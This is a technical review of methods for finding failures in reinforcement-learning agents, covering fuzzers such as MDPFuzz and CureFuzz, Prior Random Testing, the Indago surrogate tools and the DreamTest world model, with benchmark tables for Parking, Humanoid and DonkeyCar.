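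The reward-only version was missing from the code for every task except Bipedal Walker, where it still computed the familiarity measure but didn't use it. When Mazouni and Gotlieb asked about the missing versions, Pang and colleagues suggested creating them the same way. In the original comparison, the reward-only version may therefore have lost testing time to this slow calculation.

Mazouni and Gotlieb fixed the bugs, removed the unused calculation and repeated the comparison on four tasks. The reward-only version now found more failures on every task except CARLA. On the other three, it ran as many tests in less than six hours as the full version ran in twelve.

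Speed explained only part of the reward-only version's advantage. Mazouni and Gotlieb next rewrote both versions from scratch, added three tasks and gave each method 5,000 tests, however long they took. The reward-only version found at least as many failures as the version with the familiarity measure on all seven tasks, including 33% more in CARLA and 175% more on ACAS Xu. They tried 20 combinations of settings for the statistical models, and none made the familiarity measure worthwhile.

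They noticed that most densities came out close to either zero or infinity. The formula makes this likely, because it multiplies hundreds of fractions together. If each of 300 fractions is 0.9, the product is about 2 in 100 trillion, and if each is 1.1, the product is about 2.6 trillion. A small bias in the models can therefore decide whether a run counts as unfamiliar, whatever the agent did. (The original code capped each fraction at 1, a change that the MDPFuzz paper does not mention.)

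The replication did support the use of reward. Both versions found more failures than random testing on six of the seven tasks and tied with it on Lunar Lander, where the agent failed least often, on about 0.5% of starts. Mazouni and Gotlieb ran that agent from 4 million evenly spaced starts to see whether its failures were scattered too evenly for any search to exploit. They found dense regions of failures that the fuzzers had not exploited.

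The replication confirmed that the familiarity measure is slow, and Mazouni and Gotlieb recommend against using it. Lin and colleagues nonetheless later cited the replication as having verified that the measure is effective but slow. MDPFuzz is still a common baseline, including for DreamTest in 2026.

### Other searches from the same period

#### Joining parts of different episodes

*A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2022) applies a genetic algorithm to whole episodes instead of starting configurations. Its method, STARLA, favours episodes that have a low reward, that a classifier rates as likely to fail, or in which the agent was nearly undecided between two actions.

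For crossover, STARLA finds states in two episodes for which the agent's network predicts similar future rewards for every action, then joins the beginning of one episode to the end of the other at those states. STARLA waits until the end of the search to run the agent on the joined episodes. This saves simulation time, but some of the joined episodes could never have happened. If the agent departs from a joined episode during the final check, STARLA replaces what the agent observes with the state recorded in the episode.

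That replacement changes the agent's observations, which a search over configurations should not do. Zolfagharian and colleagues argue that the swapped states are very similar, since 94% of the pairs in Cart Pole had a cosine distance below 0.25. But two states that close can still differ in direction by up to 41 degrees, and cosine distance does not measure differences in size. A failure found this way needs to be confirmed in an unaltered run.

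On Cart Pole, STARLA found 2,367 failures in 5,441 episodes, compared with 1,789 for random testing. On Mountain Car, it found 466 in 2,948, compared with 390. The agents were weak, failing in 33% of random-testing episodes on Cart Pole and 13% on Mountain Car. These results show a modest gain on agents that fail often and provide little information about rare failures.

#### Looking for the last moment to act

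A search can also find dangerous situations without using the agent. *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* (Tappler, Cano Córdoba and colleagues, 2022) describes a program that plays *Super Mario Bros.* by trying actions one after another. Whenever Mario dies, the program goes back a step and tries another action, until it reaches the end of the level.

The places where the search had to go back are called boundary states. From a boundary state, Mario can still survive, but at least one available action leads to a position where death is certain. For example, Mario may be running towards a pit and have one last moment to jump.

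To test an agent, Tappler and colleagues replay the program's moves up to a boundary state and let the agent play the next 40 steps. They repeat each test ten times. An agent that could only run and jump to the right died in about 10% of these tests, while the agent with the largest set of moves died in about 38%. Deaths were least common at the boundary states early in the level, which the agent had explored most during training.

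Mario's position is survivable in all of these tests, because the program finished the level from there. But the agent might never reach that position through its own play, so a death rate of 38% is weak evidence of how often it dies when it starts the level normally.

The study also found a correlation of −0.7 between average reward and the frequency of deaths across agents at four stages of training, so agents with higher rewards tended to die less often. A fuzzer needs a more specific measure, because it has to rank different tests of the same agent, which may pass nearly all of them.

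#### Curiosity

He, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process*, kept the search for unfamiliar behaviour but replaced MDPFuzz's slow statistical models. Their fuzzer, CureFuzz, uses two small neural networks with the same structure. The first has random weights that never change. The second is trained to reproduce the first one's output on every state the tests visit. It becomes accurate on those states, so a large error indicates an unfamiliar one. On Bipedal Walker, this took about 0.01 seconds per test, compared with nearly a second for MDPFuzz.

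CureFuzz picks configurations from its pool in proportion to

e^(−αr) + e^(βi) + γd,

where r is the total reward, i is the average error over the run, and d is the distance between the final states of two runs that began almost identically. The constants α, β and γ set the balance between the terms. A configuration can therefore earn more tests through a low reward, unfamiliar states or an unpredictable ending.

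In 12 hours, CureFuzz found 658 falls on Bipedal Walker, compared with 126 for MDPFuzz. On the other four systems, it found roughly 1.5 to 2.5 times as many failures as MDPFuzz. However, MDPFuzz was a weak baseline, since the replication found that it did better without its main feature.

A third method, G-Model, uses a generative model to produce new tests. In Coop Navi, it found 185 failures, compared with 85 for CureFuzz. Most of G-Model's failures had agents placed near the edges of the area, while CureFuzz's were more spread out.

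#### Counting different failures

In *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning*, Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024) objected to ranking methods by the number of failures they find, because a hundred similar crashes may come from one weakness. They used quality diversity search, the archive method that DSAGE had applied to mazes. Each cell of their archive holds the configuration with the lowest reward found so far for one kind of behaviour.

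This search found more diverse failures than MDPFuzz on three tasks, without using more tests. All the tests were deterministic. Mazouni, Gotlieb and colleagues later relaxed this restriction in *Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning Policy Testing*.

### Agents that rarely fail

Lin and colleagues compared several of these methods in 2026 on the four agents described earlier, which failed on only 56 to 226 of 100,000 random starts. They counted the tests each method needed to find its first failure. Their own method, Prior Random Testing, does not use reward and instead tries the extremes first, then spreads its tests evenly.

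With a single setting, the method places each new test as far as possible from the nearest earlier one. Suppose the setting runs from 0 to 1 and there are already tests at 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7. The method picks 1 next, because it is 0.3 from the nearest test. It then picks 0.5, the middle of the widest gap, which is only 0.2 from its neighbours. The method favours the edges because a test there has neighbours on only one side.

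Finding the most isolated point is very slow when there are many settings, so the method approximates it by choosing one setting at a time. It starts with the setting that has the widest gap and picks a value in that gap. It then chooses the next setting using only the earlier tests whose values for the first setting are close to the new one. Lin and colleagues wanted to begin in the middle for Mountain Car, so they cut each range in half and reversed both halves, which moves the edges to the centre. The tester can generate the whole list of tests before running the agent.

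The table shows the average number of tests before the first failure, over 20 repetitions.

| Method | Cart Pole | Lunar Lander | Mountain Car | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior Random Testing | 63 | 70 | 444 | 525 |
| Random testing | 492 | 533 | 2,177 | 1,261 |
| MDPFuzz | 2,341 | 616 | 96 | 1,268 |
| CureFuzz | 2,183 | 614 | 1,502 | 1,117 |
| Quality diversity | 1,617 | 567 | 656 | 1,789 |

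MDPFuzz's count of 96 tests on Mountain Car cannot include the runs used to prepare it, because Lin and colleagues gave both MDPFuzz and CureFuzz a starting pool of 2,000 random configurations that the agent had already passed. With those runs included, MDPFuzz needed about 2,100, roughly as many as random testing. At this agent's failure rate, a tester who drew 2,000 random starts to fill the pool would have about a 67% chance of finding a failure before the fuzzing began. The count of 96 is fair only if the tester already has a record of successful runs.

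#### When reward points towards failure

Lin and colleagues explain most of these differences by mapping the reward for thousands of starts on each task. In Cart Pole, the agent earns one point for every step it keeps the pole up, and a run ends in success after 500 steps. Every successful run therefore scores 500, whether the pole barely wobbled or nearly fell, so a fuzzer can't use reward to choose among the successful starts in its pool.

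This explains why MDPFuzz did no better than random testing on Cart Pole, but not why it needed nearly five times as many tests. It probably wasted tests by making small changes to starts that the agent had already passed. Most of the altered starts would be easy for the agent too, while random testing also tries starts far from any in the pool.

In Mountain Car, the agent loses a point for every step it takes and fails if it needs more than 200. A starting state from which it needs 190 steps is therefore closer to failure than one from which it needs 120, and the reward works like the robustness scores that engineers use to test aircraft and car controllers. Low-reward starting states surround the failures, so a search that moves towards lower reward will tend to reach them.

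In Lunar Lander, reward is a misleading guide to failures. Some starting configurations in the middle of the range lead to a safe landing with a low score, while the failures lie towards one corner. In Humanoid, some failures are next to configurations with a medium reward, but others are among configurations with a high reward.

The Humanoid results also vary much more from one search to the next. Prior Random Testing beat random testing by a statistically significant margin, but its leads over CureFuzz and quality diversity were not significant. Those two methods sometimes found a failure quickly and sometimes took a very long time. Their longest searches took 7,858 and 7,992 tests, compared with 1,461 for Prior Random Testing. (MDPFuzz ran without its familiarity measure on this task, because analysing a single run would have taken about nine minutes.)

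#### Blocks and isolated points

Lin and colleagues trained three agents with different algorithms on each of Cart Pole, Lunar Lander and Mountain Car, then tested every agent on up to 100,000 evenly spaced starting conditions to see where it failed. Some failures formed solid blocks, which appeared in similar places for all three agents trained on a task. Others were single points surrounded by starting conditions that the agent handled.

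The shared blocks support the failure predictor's assumption that much of the danger comes from the configuration rather than the particular agent. They are also the easiest failures to find, since a method that spreads its tests evenly will soon place one inside a large block. Neither the difficulty of the task nor the results of nearby tests help much in finding an isolated failure, and spacing tests evenly helps only by avoiding repeated tests of the same small area.

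Some of the isolated failures may be part of small blocks of failures. Cart Pole has four settings, and 100,000 evenly spread tests cover only about 18 values of each. Neighbouring tests are therefore about 6% of the range apart, and a block narrower than that could contain just one test. A tester can check by running the agent from many more starts close to the failure.

#### What the comparison leaves out

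The fuzzers' developers could reply that Lin and colleagues measured the wrong thing, because MDPFuzz and CureFuzz were built to find as many failures as possible in a fixed time and the count stopped at the first. The replication had found that the fuzzers outperformed random testing on Cart Pole, but it used a different agent and counted every failure in 5,000 tests. A developer who wants to know how far a weakness extends needs many examples of it, and a fuzzer that has found one failure can look for others nearby.

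Lin and colleagues acknowledge this difference. They observed that quality diversity found many failures by repeatedly altering the first ones. It also missed a group of failures at the left edge of the Cart Pole range, and they doubt that more tests would have found it. G-Model did worse on Mountain Car, where it found a failure in only one of 20 searches. It tends to search near the edges, which helped in Coop Navi, but the Mountain Car failures were nearer the middle.

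Lin and colleagues also report that Prior Random Testing produced the most diverse tests, while quality diversity produced some of the least diverse. They measured diversity by how widely the starting configurations were spread, but quality diversity is designed to vary the agent's behaviour. Two starting configurations that are far apart can lead to the same crash, so this result does not show which method found more kinds of failure.

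A weakness of Prior Random Testing is that it depends on a person's guess about which starting conditions are hard. That guess was slightly wrong even for Mountain Car, which has only two settings. Guessing well would be harder for a robot that works from camera images, as the surprising effect of table height in Majumdar and colleagues' experiments suggests.

The result also depends on where the tester sets the limits of the range. Lin and colleagues changed the standard limits for three of their four tasks, although they checked with other agents that the failing starts were solvable. If the pole were allowed to start further off balance, starts at the edge of the range would be harder, and a method that begins there would find a failure sooner in the same agent.

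Lin and colleagues suggest combining the approaches, using evenly spread tests to find a first failure and then a more focused search to explore around it. This should work well when failures form blocks. If the failure is an isolated point, the focused search would find little, and the tester would have to go back to spreading tests over the rest of the range.

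## From 2023: surrogate models that steer the search

Most of the fuzzers had to run the agent on every configuration they tried. Uesato and colleagues' failure predictor did not have to, but it could only choose among configurations that a random generator had produced. In 2023, Biagiola and Tonella combined the two approaches in a tool called Indago. It alters configurations step by step, as a fuzzer does, but scores each altered copy with a learned model and runs the agent only on the final result.

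Indago builds its surrogate from the agent's training log, so it needs no new runs for this step, whereas DSAGE trained its surrogate on new runs of the finished agent.

### Training the surrogate

Biagiola and Tonella train a small neural network to predict whether the agent will fail in a given configuration. Each episode in the log provides one training example, a configuration labeled with whether the agent failed. The network's prediction is a number between 0 and 1.

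Uesato and colleagues had given their predictor the stage of training as an extra input, because early failures often reflect a weak agent rather than a hard configuration. Indago instead drops the earliest episodes from the log. The best classifiers came from dropping the first 50% for Parking, 10% for a walking humanoid and 30% for a car on a track.

Failures are rare in the rest of the log. If 200 of 6,000 episodes failed, a network could be right 97% of the time by never predicting a failure. Biagiola and Tonella therefore give each example the weight

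N / (2 × number of examples with the same label),

where N is the total number of examples. In this case a failure has a weight of 15 and a success a weight of about 0.52, so the 200 failures together count as much as the 5,800 successes.

To choose a classifier for each task, they compared networks of different depths, trained with different amounts of the log removed. Among those with a recall of at least 10% (the share of failures flagged), they kept the one with the highest precision (the share of flagged configurations that had failed). They put precision first because every false alarm wastes a run of the agent, while a search can miss many failures and still find others.

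Hill climbing or a genetic algorithm then searches for a configuration that maximizes the failure prediction. Either can start from random configurations or from logged failures, excluding those from the first 30% of episodes. Each search has a time limit of 5 or 30 seconds, depending on the task, and returns one configuration to run.

### Choosing which setting to change

A search can alter a configuration by picking a setting at random, but many such changes will hardly affect the prediction. Indago's alternative is saliency-guided mutation, which uses the gradient of the classifier's output. For a configuration with settings x₁, …, x_d and failure prediction f, it calculates

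∂f/∂x₁, …, ∂f/∂x_d.

Each derivative is the rate at which the prediction changes as that setting increases. The search changes the setting whose derivative has the largest absolute value, increasing it if the derivative is positive and decreasing it if the derivative is negative.

In Biagiola and Tonella's Parking example, the heading is 0.0 and a car stands in spot 19, beside the target. The agent failed on this configuration during training but can now handle it. Suppose the classifier's prediction is 0.20 and the derivative is 0.6 for the heading, −0.02 for the x position and close to zero for everything else. The search should then increase the heading.

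The gradient gives only the direction of the change, and the search picks the size at random. If it picks 0.5, the car faces the opposite way. Extending the gradient in a straight line would predict 0.20 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.50, but a gradient is accurate only for tiny changes, so the classifier has to score the altered configuration. If that score is the highest among the altered copies, hill climbing continues from that configuration. When the search time runs out, the tester runs the agent on the resulting configuration in the simulator. The agent may fail to turn the car round and park before the time limit, or it may park without trouble, in which case the prediction was wrong.

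This method is poorly suited to some settings. A heading of 0.99 is almost the same direction as 0.0, but the two values are at opposite ends of the classifier's input range. A parking spot is either empty or occupied, so a tiny change in its value may have a different effect from adding a whole car.

### The three benchmark tasks

Biagiola and Tonella tested Indago on Parking and two other tasks, and later studies have reused all three.

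In Humanoid, the agent controls 17 joints of a two-legged robot in the MuJoCo physics simulator and has to make it walk. The configuration sets the robot's initial position and joint angles (24 numbers) and its initial velocities (23 numbers). Each number may differ from its standard value by at most 0.03. The episode is a failure if the robot falls, meaning that its abdomen leaves a permitted range of heights, and a success if the robot is still up after 300 time steps.

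In DonkeyCar, the agent steers a car and controls its throttle using images from a front camera. It fails if the car leaves the road and succeeds if the car reaches the end of the track. The configuration defines the track as a list of 12 commands, each with a value. For example, a straight of length 2, an angle of 15.2 degrees and a left turn of length 3 produce a short straight followed by a left bend of 3 × 15.2 = 45.6 degrees. A valid track can't cross itself or turn more sharply than 170 degrees, and it needs at least three bends, including one of at least 120 degrees.

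That last rule, the requirement for difficult bends, keeps the tracks from being too easy. When Biagiola and Tonella removed it, unguided hill climbing from random tracks found 1 failure per 100 configurations instead of 3, and the genetic algorithm found 3 instead of 6.

The table shows the size of each agent's training log and the quality of the classifier that Indago learned from it.

| Task | Training episodes | Failures after the first 30% of episodes | Classifier's precision | Classifier's recall |
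|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 8,789 | 206 | 24% | 17% |
| Humanoid | 6,965 | 270 | 62% | 48% |
| DonkeyCar | 11,274 | 194 | 25% | 12% |

### Where "50% more failures" comes from

Each method produced 100 configurations per task, and Biagiola and Tonella repeated this ten times. With ten runs per configuration in Humanoid and DonkeyCar, this took 210,000 agent runs.

Indago's main baseline was Uesato and colleagues' rule of running the best of many random configurations. The baseline had the same time limit as Indago and used the same classifier, so the comparison tests the search rather than the classifier. The table gives the average number of failures per 100 configurations. The last row comes from a separate comparison with the same agents.

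| Method | Starting point | Choice of changes | Parking | Humanoid | DonkeyCar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | – | – | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Best of many random configurations | – | – | 13 | 1 | 5 |
| Hill climbing | Random | Random | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Hill climbing | Old failure | Random | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Hill climbing | Random | Saliency | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Hill climbing (recommended) | Old failure | Saliency | 13 | 3 | 11 |
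| Genetic algorithm | Random | Random | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| Genetic algorithm | Old failures | Random | 11 | 2 | 22 |
| Genetic algorithm | Random | Saliency | 8 | 1 | 5 |
| Genetic algorithm | Old failures | Saliency | 27 | 4 | 42 |
| Replaying old failures | – | – | 31 | 1 | 13 |

Biagiola and Tonella report that their recommended setting finds 50% more failures than the baseline. It averages 9 failures across the three tasks, while the baseline averages 6.3, which they round to 6; without rounding, the gain is about 42%. The recommended setting finds eight more failures in total, six in DonkeyCar and two in Humanoid, and the two methods find the same number in Parking.

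The differences between tasks fit how the configurations are built. Parking has few constraints and mostly discrete settings, so a generator can produce a large pool of valid layouts in five seconds, and some will score highly. A random DonkeyCar track often breaks a rule, so the generator spends much of its time on invalid tracks, and altering a valid track is faster. In Humanoid, random sampling is also fast, but the pool covers very little of a space with 47 continuous dimensions.

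The search worked best when it started from old failures and used saliency to choose what to change. In Parking, hill climbing found 13 failures with both, 5 or 6 with only one, and 4 with neither. Biagiola and Tonella describe saliency as almost always more effective than random changes, but in DonkeyCar it found slightly fewer failures when the search started from random tracks.

#### More failures, but fewer kinds

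The genetic algorithm found far more failures than hill climbing, but Biagiola and Tonella recommend hill climbing because its failures were more varied. To measure variety, they grouped similar configurations into clusters, and separately did the same for the agent's trajectories. They then calculated the entropy of each set of failures, which is 0% if all the failures are in one cluster and 100% if they are spread evenly over all clusters.

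In Parking, the entropy of the failing configurations was 93% for hill climbing and only 2% for the genetic algorithm, so nearly all of the genetic algorithm's 27 failures had similar starting conditions. In DonkeyCar, the genetic algorithm's failing tracks had an entropy of 98%, but the trajectories on them had an entropy of only 13%, so most of its 42 failures were the same kind of crash on different tracks. Hill climbing's 11 failures there had a trajectory entropy of 87%.

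In Parking, hill climbing found failures where the car hit the one next to the target and others where it ran out of time before reaching the right heading. In Humanoid, one robot fell within about 70 steps. Another nearly fell at around step 120, recovered, and then fell after about 200 steps.

### Replaying old failures worked better in Parking

Replaying the logged failures produced 31 failures in Parking, more than any version of Indago. These were as varied as those from hill climbing and more varied than those from the genetic algorithm. In DonkeyCar, replay was about as good as the recommended setting. It was clearly worse than both of Indago's best settings only in Humanoid.

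The Parking result suggests that hill climbing often made its seeds easier for the agent. If replay used the same budget of 100 configurations as the other methods, the finished agent still failed on nearly a third of the old failures. Hill climbing started from such failures and raised their predicted danger, but the agent failed on only 13% of the resulting configurations. A tester can avoid this by running each seed before altering it, although that doubles the number of agent runs.

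Biagiola and Tonella reply that replay can't produce anything new, and that the two methods find different failures. They support this with Gini purity, a measure of how far each cluster is dominated by one method. If a share p of a cluster's failures comes from replay and the rest from Indago, its purity is

p² + (1 − p)²,

which is 50% for an even mix and 100% if only one method reached the cluster. The average was 68% for hill climbing, equivalent to a mix of about 80 to 20, and 81% for the genetic algorithm.

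However, 50% is too low a baseline when one method finds more failures than the other. In Humanoid, hill climbing found three failures for every one that replay found, so mixing the failures at random would give a purity of about 63%. Small clusters also tend to look pure by chance. The figures therefore support some difference between the methods, but less than a comparison with 50% suggests. Biagiola and Tonella's advice to use both is still sensible, because replay needs neither a classifier nor a search.

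### How a weak classifier can guide a search

The Parking classifier had a precision of 24%, so about three out of four configurations it flagged were false alarms. But only about 3% of the configurations in the last 70% of the log failed, so a flagged configuration was still several times more likely than average to have failed.

Nor does hill climbing need accurate probabilities. As with the 2018 predictor, it is enough if more dangerous configurations usually get higher predictions.

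However, a search for the highest prediction also favours configurations whose danger the classifier overestimates. The DonkeyCar classifier also had low recall, recognising only 12% of the logged failures, so it may not guide the search towards some kinds of failure at all.

High precision did not guarantee success either. Humanoid's classifier was by far the most precise, at 62%, yet the recommended search found only 3 failures per 100 configurations. Choosing the best of a random pool found just 1, so the low count can't be explained only by alterations that exploited the classifier's errors. More likely, the classifier was good at recognising situations that had been dangerous for earlier agents but no longer were. Biagiola and Tonella measured precision against the log, which records earlier agents' failures, and replaying those failures made the finished agent fail only once.

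The assumption behind the 2018 predictor therefore held to different degrees for these agents. Many old failures persisted in Parking, some in DonkeyCar and very few in Humanoid. Before training a surrogate, a tester could replay a sample of the log to estimate how useful the log is.

### Learning from near-failures

In a follow-up, Biagiola and Tonella tested agents for which replay was almost useless. They trained these agents on easier versions of the tasks, with no parked cars in Parking, variations of at most 0.01 in Humanoid, and tracks in DonkeyCar that needed only two bends and could turn by at most 130 degrees. After the first 30% of episodes, the logs contained only 17 failures in Parking and 13 in DonkeyCar. The Humanoid log had 318, but the finished agent succeeded on almost all of them.

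So few failures are a poor basis for a classifier, so they also trained a regressor, a network that predicts a continuous measure of how close each episode came to failure. The tester has to define this measure for each task:

- **Parking:** the length of the episode, since a long one may mean that the agent struggled.
- **Humanoid:** the smallest distance between the abdomen's height and the limits of its permitted range.
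- **DonkeyCar:** the car's greatest distance from the centre of the track.

They rescaled each measure so that 0 meant failure and larger values meant a safer episode. The search then looked for configurations with the lowest predicted value. These values are similar to the robustness scores used for aircraft and cars, except that the search predicts them instead of running the system to obtain them. A successful episode in which the robot nearly fell provides useful information, whereas a classifier would treat it like any other success.

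Both versions of Indago used hill climbing with saliency and started from random configurations.

| Method | Parking | Humanoid | DonkeyCar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Replaying old failures | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Indago with a classifier | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Indago with a regressor | 3 | 12 | 10 |

On Humanoid, replaying the log found one failure, while the regressor trained on the same log found 12. A log can therefore remain useful after the agent has learned to handle most of the failures recorded in it. Humanoid also had plenty of failures for a classifier to learn from, so the regressor's advantage there probably came from its more detailed labels.

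In Parking, the regressor did no better than the classifier. Biagiola and Tonella suggest that episode length measures danger poorly, because a car that starts far from its target takes longer even if the agent drives well. With a regressor, the tester must therefore again write a gradual score by hand, and may gain nothing from the regressor if that score uses the wrong measure.

### Searching for danger and variety together

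Indago finds varied failures only if its separate searches happen to end in different places. In *The Pursuit of Diversity*, Bartlett, Liem and Panichella (2025) made variety an explicit goal. Their extension, Indago-Nexus, uses the same kind of classifier but scores each configuration separately on its failure prediction and its distance from the configurations the tool has already selected.

Suppose a search has four candidates:

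| Candidate | Predicted failure | Distance from earlier selections |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 1 |
| B | 0.90 | 6 |
| C | 0.30 | 7 |
| D | 0.85 | 4 |

Candidate B beats D on both scores, so the search can discard D. None of the other three beats another on both, so together they form the Pareto front. Indago-Nexus can select the candidate with the highest failure prediction (A) or the knee point (B), which offers the best compromise between the two scores. Moving from B to A would gain 0.05 in predicted failure but lose most of the distance, while moving from B to C would gain little distance and lose most of the predicted failure.

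A genetic algorithm evolves 50 configurations at a time, starting from old failures and using saliency to choose changes. When the front stops improving, or after 50 rounds, the tool adds one configuration to its archive and starts again. In each new search, configurations must be far from everything in the archive to score well on distance. The tester runs the agent only on the archived configurations.

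Bartlett and colleagues compared Indago-Nexus with Indago's genetic algorithm, running each 50 times. They clustered the failing trajectories and counted each cluster that a method reached as one distinct failure. In Parking, Indago-Nexus found fewer failures in total (a median of 10, compared with 14.5) but more distinct ones (7, compared with 5). In DonkeyCar it found 5.5 distinct failures, compared with 3, although the number varied widely between runs. In Humanoid both methods found only one.

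The choice of baseline may exaggerate Indago-Nexus's gain in variety. The baseline was Indago's genetic algorithm, chosen because it had found the most failures in the original study. But Biagiola and Tonella had recommended hill climbing because the genetic algorithm's failures were so alike. The comparison does not show whether Indago-Nexus finds more distinct failures than Indago does with hill climbing.

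Bartlett and colleagues also report that Indago-Nexus found its first failure up to 67% sooner. Much of that gain may come from its stopping rule, which ends a search once it no longer improves. Indago's times hardly varied between runs, as one would expect if each search used up a fixed time limit.

In Parking, selecting the candidate with the highest predicted danger found a median of 7 real failures, compared with 10 for the knee point, even though the knee point gives up some predicted danger. Maximizing the prediction may have led the search to the classifier's mistakes, as hill climbing's losses to replay also suggest. In DonkeyCar, however, the highest prediction found 34 to 50 failures, compared with about 30 for the knee point.

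### Which surrogate to use

Bartlett and colleagues returned to the choice of surrogate in *Surrogate reloaded*, posted in May 2026. They compared five types on the same three tasks and found that the best one depended on the task, according to Xu and colleagues.

In 2026, Xu and colleagues tested surrogates that included five using only the configuration. Two were the neural-network classifier and the regressor, and the other three were older kinds of model. Kriging estimates a configuration's danger from the results of similar ones and also estimates its own uncertainty. A polynomial model uses products of settings as well as the settings themselves. A radial basis function (RBF) network measures how close a configuration is to a set of reference points.

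They reran logged configurations with the finished agent and checked how well each surrogate ranked the real failures above the successes. They measured this by the area under the precision–recall curve, which is roughly the average precision going down the list from the configuration predicted most likely to fail. A perfect ranking scores 1.

| Surrogate | Parking | Humanoid | DonkeyCar |
|---|---|---|---|
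| Random ranking | 0.014 | 0.066 | 0.128 |
| Neural-network classifier | 0.061 | 0.149 | 0.235 |
| Regressor | 0.030 | 0.132 | 0.204 |
| Kriging | 0.048 | 0.148 | 0.247 |
| Polynomial | 0.049 | 0.177 | 0.304 |
| RBF network | 0.039 | 0.167 | 0.236 |

The neural network did best in Parking, and the polynomial did best in the other two tasks. The Parking scores varied so much between ten random splits of the data that the neural network's lead there could be due to chance. The polynomial's lead in DonkeyCar is clearer.

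The regressor came last in all three tasks, although it had been the best choice in Biagiola and Tonella's follow-up. The two results are compatible. Xu and colleagues used logs with 132 to 836 failures, enough to train a classifier, and measured how well each model ranked ordinary configurations. Biagiola and Tonella counted the failures found by a search that followed the model's gradient. Training on near-failures may give a model a better gradient for that search, even if the model ranks ordinary configurations less well.

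The polynomial may have done well in DonkeyCar because the configuration describes a bend by its length and its angle per unit of length, and the total angle is the product of the two. A polynomial model receives that product directly, while the other models have to learn it from examples. A tester could check this by adding the total angle of each bend to the other surrogates' inputs and seeing whether they then do as well.

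## 2026: imagined episodes and a recount of earlier results

Most of the surrogates described so far predict pass or fail directly from a configuration, without using the training log's record of what the agent observed and did at every step. Xu and colleagues built DreamTest, which learns from these records to predict a whole episode step by step and then estimates how likely that episode is to end in failure. While testing it, they also corrected two faults in how researchers had evaluated earlier tools.

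The surrogate that Bhatt and colleagues used for mazes was a step in this direction, since it first predicted which squares the agent would visit and then the length of its path. But a map of visits does not show the order of events, which can affect whether a car hits another car.

### How DreamTest imagines an episode

DreamTest is a world model, a learned simulator that predicts what happens next from the current state and an action. Researchers had mainly used such models to train agents on imagined experience. Xu and colleagues adapted a standard design, the recurrent state-space model, to start from a configuration nobody had run.

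The model describes each moment of an imagined episode with two lists of numbers. One is a memory of the episode so far. The model draws the other at random from a distribution that depends on the memory, so one configuration can lead to several different episodes. For a new DonkeyCar track, it works as follows:

1. Turn the configuration into an initial memory and draw the first random list.
2. Predict the agent's next action, such as a steering command.
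3. Update the memory using the previous state, the action and the configuration, then draw a new random list.
4. Predict the probability that the episode ends at this step, and how likely an episode that ends here is to be a failure.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the episode has almost certainly ended or reaches the time limit.

The model receives the configuration again at every step, so the shape of a late bend is still available when the imagined car gets there.

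Neither the simulator nor the agent runs during this process. In step 2, the model uses an imitation of the agent learned from the logged actions, which include random exploration and actions taken by weaker versions of the agent. Unlike the 2018 predictor, DreamTest does not take the stage of training as an input, so the imagined driver may be a blend of the finished agent and its earlier versions. Xu and colleagues suggest using the real policy in future work.

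#### The failure score

The model learns to predict failure only from the last step of each logged episode, so its predictions have a clear meaning only where an episode ends. In an imagined episode, each step has a probability of being the last, so DreamTest weights the failure prediction at each step by that probability.

Let d_t be the predicted probability that the episode ends at step t if it has lasted that long, and let y_t be the failure prediction at that step. The score of one imagined episode is

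s = Σ_t (1 − d₁)(1 − d₂) … (1 − d_{t−1}) × d_t × y_t.

Here is an example with three steps:

| Step | Probability of ending, if it gets this far | Probability of ending exactly here | Failure prediction | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.020 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.405 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.9 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.45 | 0.4 | 0.180 |

The score is 0.605. A plain average of the failure predictions would give 0.5, using only the highest would give 0.9, and using only the last would give 0.4. If the episode might still be running when the model stops, the last imagined step gets the remaining probability, so the weights always add up to 1.

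DreamTest imagines K episodes for each configuration c and averages their scores:

s(c) = (s⁽¹⁾ + s⁽²⁾ + … + s⁽ᴷ⁾) / K.

The model's scores are useful for ranking configurations, but a score of 0.6 does not mean a 60% chance of failure, because Xu and colleagues trained the model on a larger share of failures than the log contains.

### How well it ranks failures

The table compares DreamTest with the best of the five surrogates that use only the configuration. As before, the measure is the area under the precision–recall curve, and the labels come from rerunning logged configurations with the finished agent.

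| Ranking | Parking | Humanoid | DonkeyCar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.014 | 0.066 | 0.128 |
| Best configuration-only surrogate | 0.061 | 0.177 | 0.304 |
| DreamTest | 0.120 | 0.198 | 0.422 |

DreamTest's lead is 97% in Parking, 12% in Humanoid and 39% in DonkeyCar, although the Humanoid difference could be due to chance. All three scores are far from the perfect score of 1. In Parking, a failing configuration ranks above a passing one about 82% of the time. In a list of 1,000 configurations with 14 failures, the average failure would therefore have about 180 passing configurations above it.

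Xu and colleagues also tested configurations outside the training distribution. When Parking episodes started outside the usual range, DreamTest scored 0.203 and the best rival 0.083. For target spots absent from training, DreamTest scored 0.067 and the best rival 0.058, which is not a significant difference.

The imagined episodes only roughly match real ones. Xu and colleagues compared the two after 30 steps, using a baseline that always predicts the average training episode. DreamTest's error was about a third smaller than the baseline's in Parking, but only 8% to 9% smaller in Humanoid and DonkeyCar. The researchers argue that this is accurate enough for ranking. The results support them, since DreamTest clearly outperforms the other surrogates in DonkeyCar, where its imagined episodes are among the least accurate.

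#### Whether imagination is what helps

DreamTest has more data than the other methods, so it might rank failures better even without imagined episodes. To check this, Xu and colleagues kept the trained world model but attached a simple classifier to its representation of the configuration. They scored this comparison against the logged outcomes, so the full model's figures differ slightly from those above.

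| Version | Parking | Humanoid | DonkeyCar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best configuration-only surrogate | 0.074 | 0.178 | 0.263 |
| DreamTest without imagination | 0.121 | 0.205 | 0.177 |
| DreamTest with one imagined episode | 0.121 | 0.187 | 0.283 |
| Full DreamTest | 0.156 | 0.210 | 0.393 |

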